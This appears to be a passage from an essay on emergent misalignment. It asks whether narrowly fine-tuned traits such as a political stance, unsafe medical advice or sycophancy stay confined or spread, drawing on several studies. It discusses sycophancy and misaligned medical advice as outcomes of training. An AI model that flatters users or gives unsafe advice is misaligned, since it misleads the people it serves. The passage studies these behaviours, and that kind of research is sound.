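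There is some evidence on the other side. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found none that fitted the narrow data as well while leaving the model better aligned elsewhere. This result and the bad medical advice that spread once the penalty was gone suggest that training tends towards the broad change unless something prevents it. But a tendency in how models learn doesn't show that a model couldn't hold a narrow value once it had one. The evidence for broad change also calls for caution, since *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment and its reversal were highly sensitive to minor details of the data, such as answer length.

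### Opinions and honesty

A political stance may also be a poor stand-in for the values that developers care about most. A stance is about one subject, whereas honesty applies to everything the model sincerely asserts. A model that is honest about medicine but dishonest about car repairs is not honest, so confinement is the wrong goal for honesty. Askell and colleagues want Claude's character and values to stay fundamentally stable whether it is helping with creative writing or a technical problem. They allow businesses that build on Claude to give it a different name and personality, but not to make it abandon its core principles. Such a personality could include an assigned opinion, but not dishonesty that harms users.

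Opinions and character traits may also behave differently in training. Sycophancy, which often means telling people what they want to hear instead of the truth, is closer to dishonesty than a political stance is. Mukherjee and colleagues found that sycophancy trained in one subject appeared at about the same rate in other subjects, whether they trained the first layers or the last. The method that partly confined unsafe advice did not confine sycophancy. A developer who confined an opinion on the death penalty by training only the last layers would have little reason to expect the same method to confine a change in honesty.

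A more useful experiment on honesty would aim for spillover rather than confinement. A developer could train a model to admit uncertainty about drug doses and then test whether it also admits uncertainty about car repairs and court rulings.
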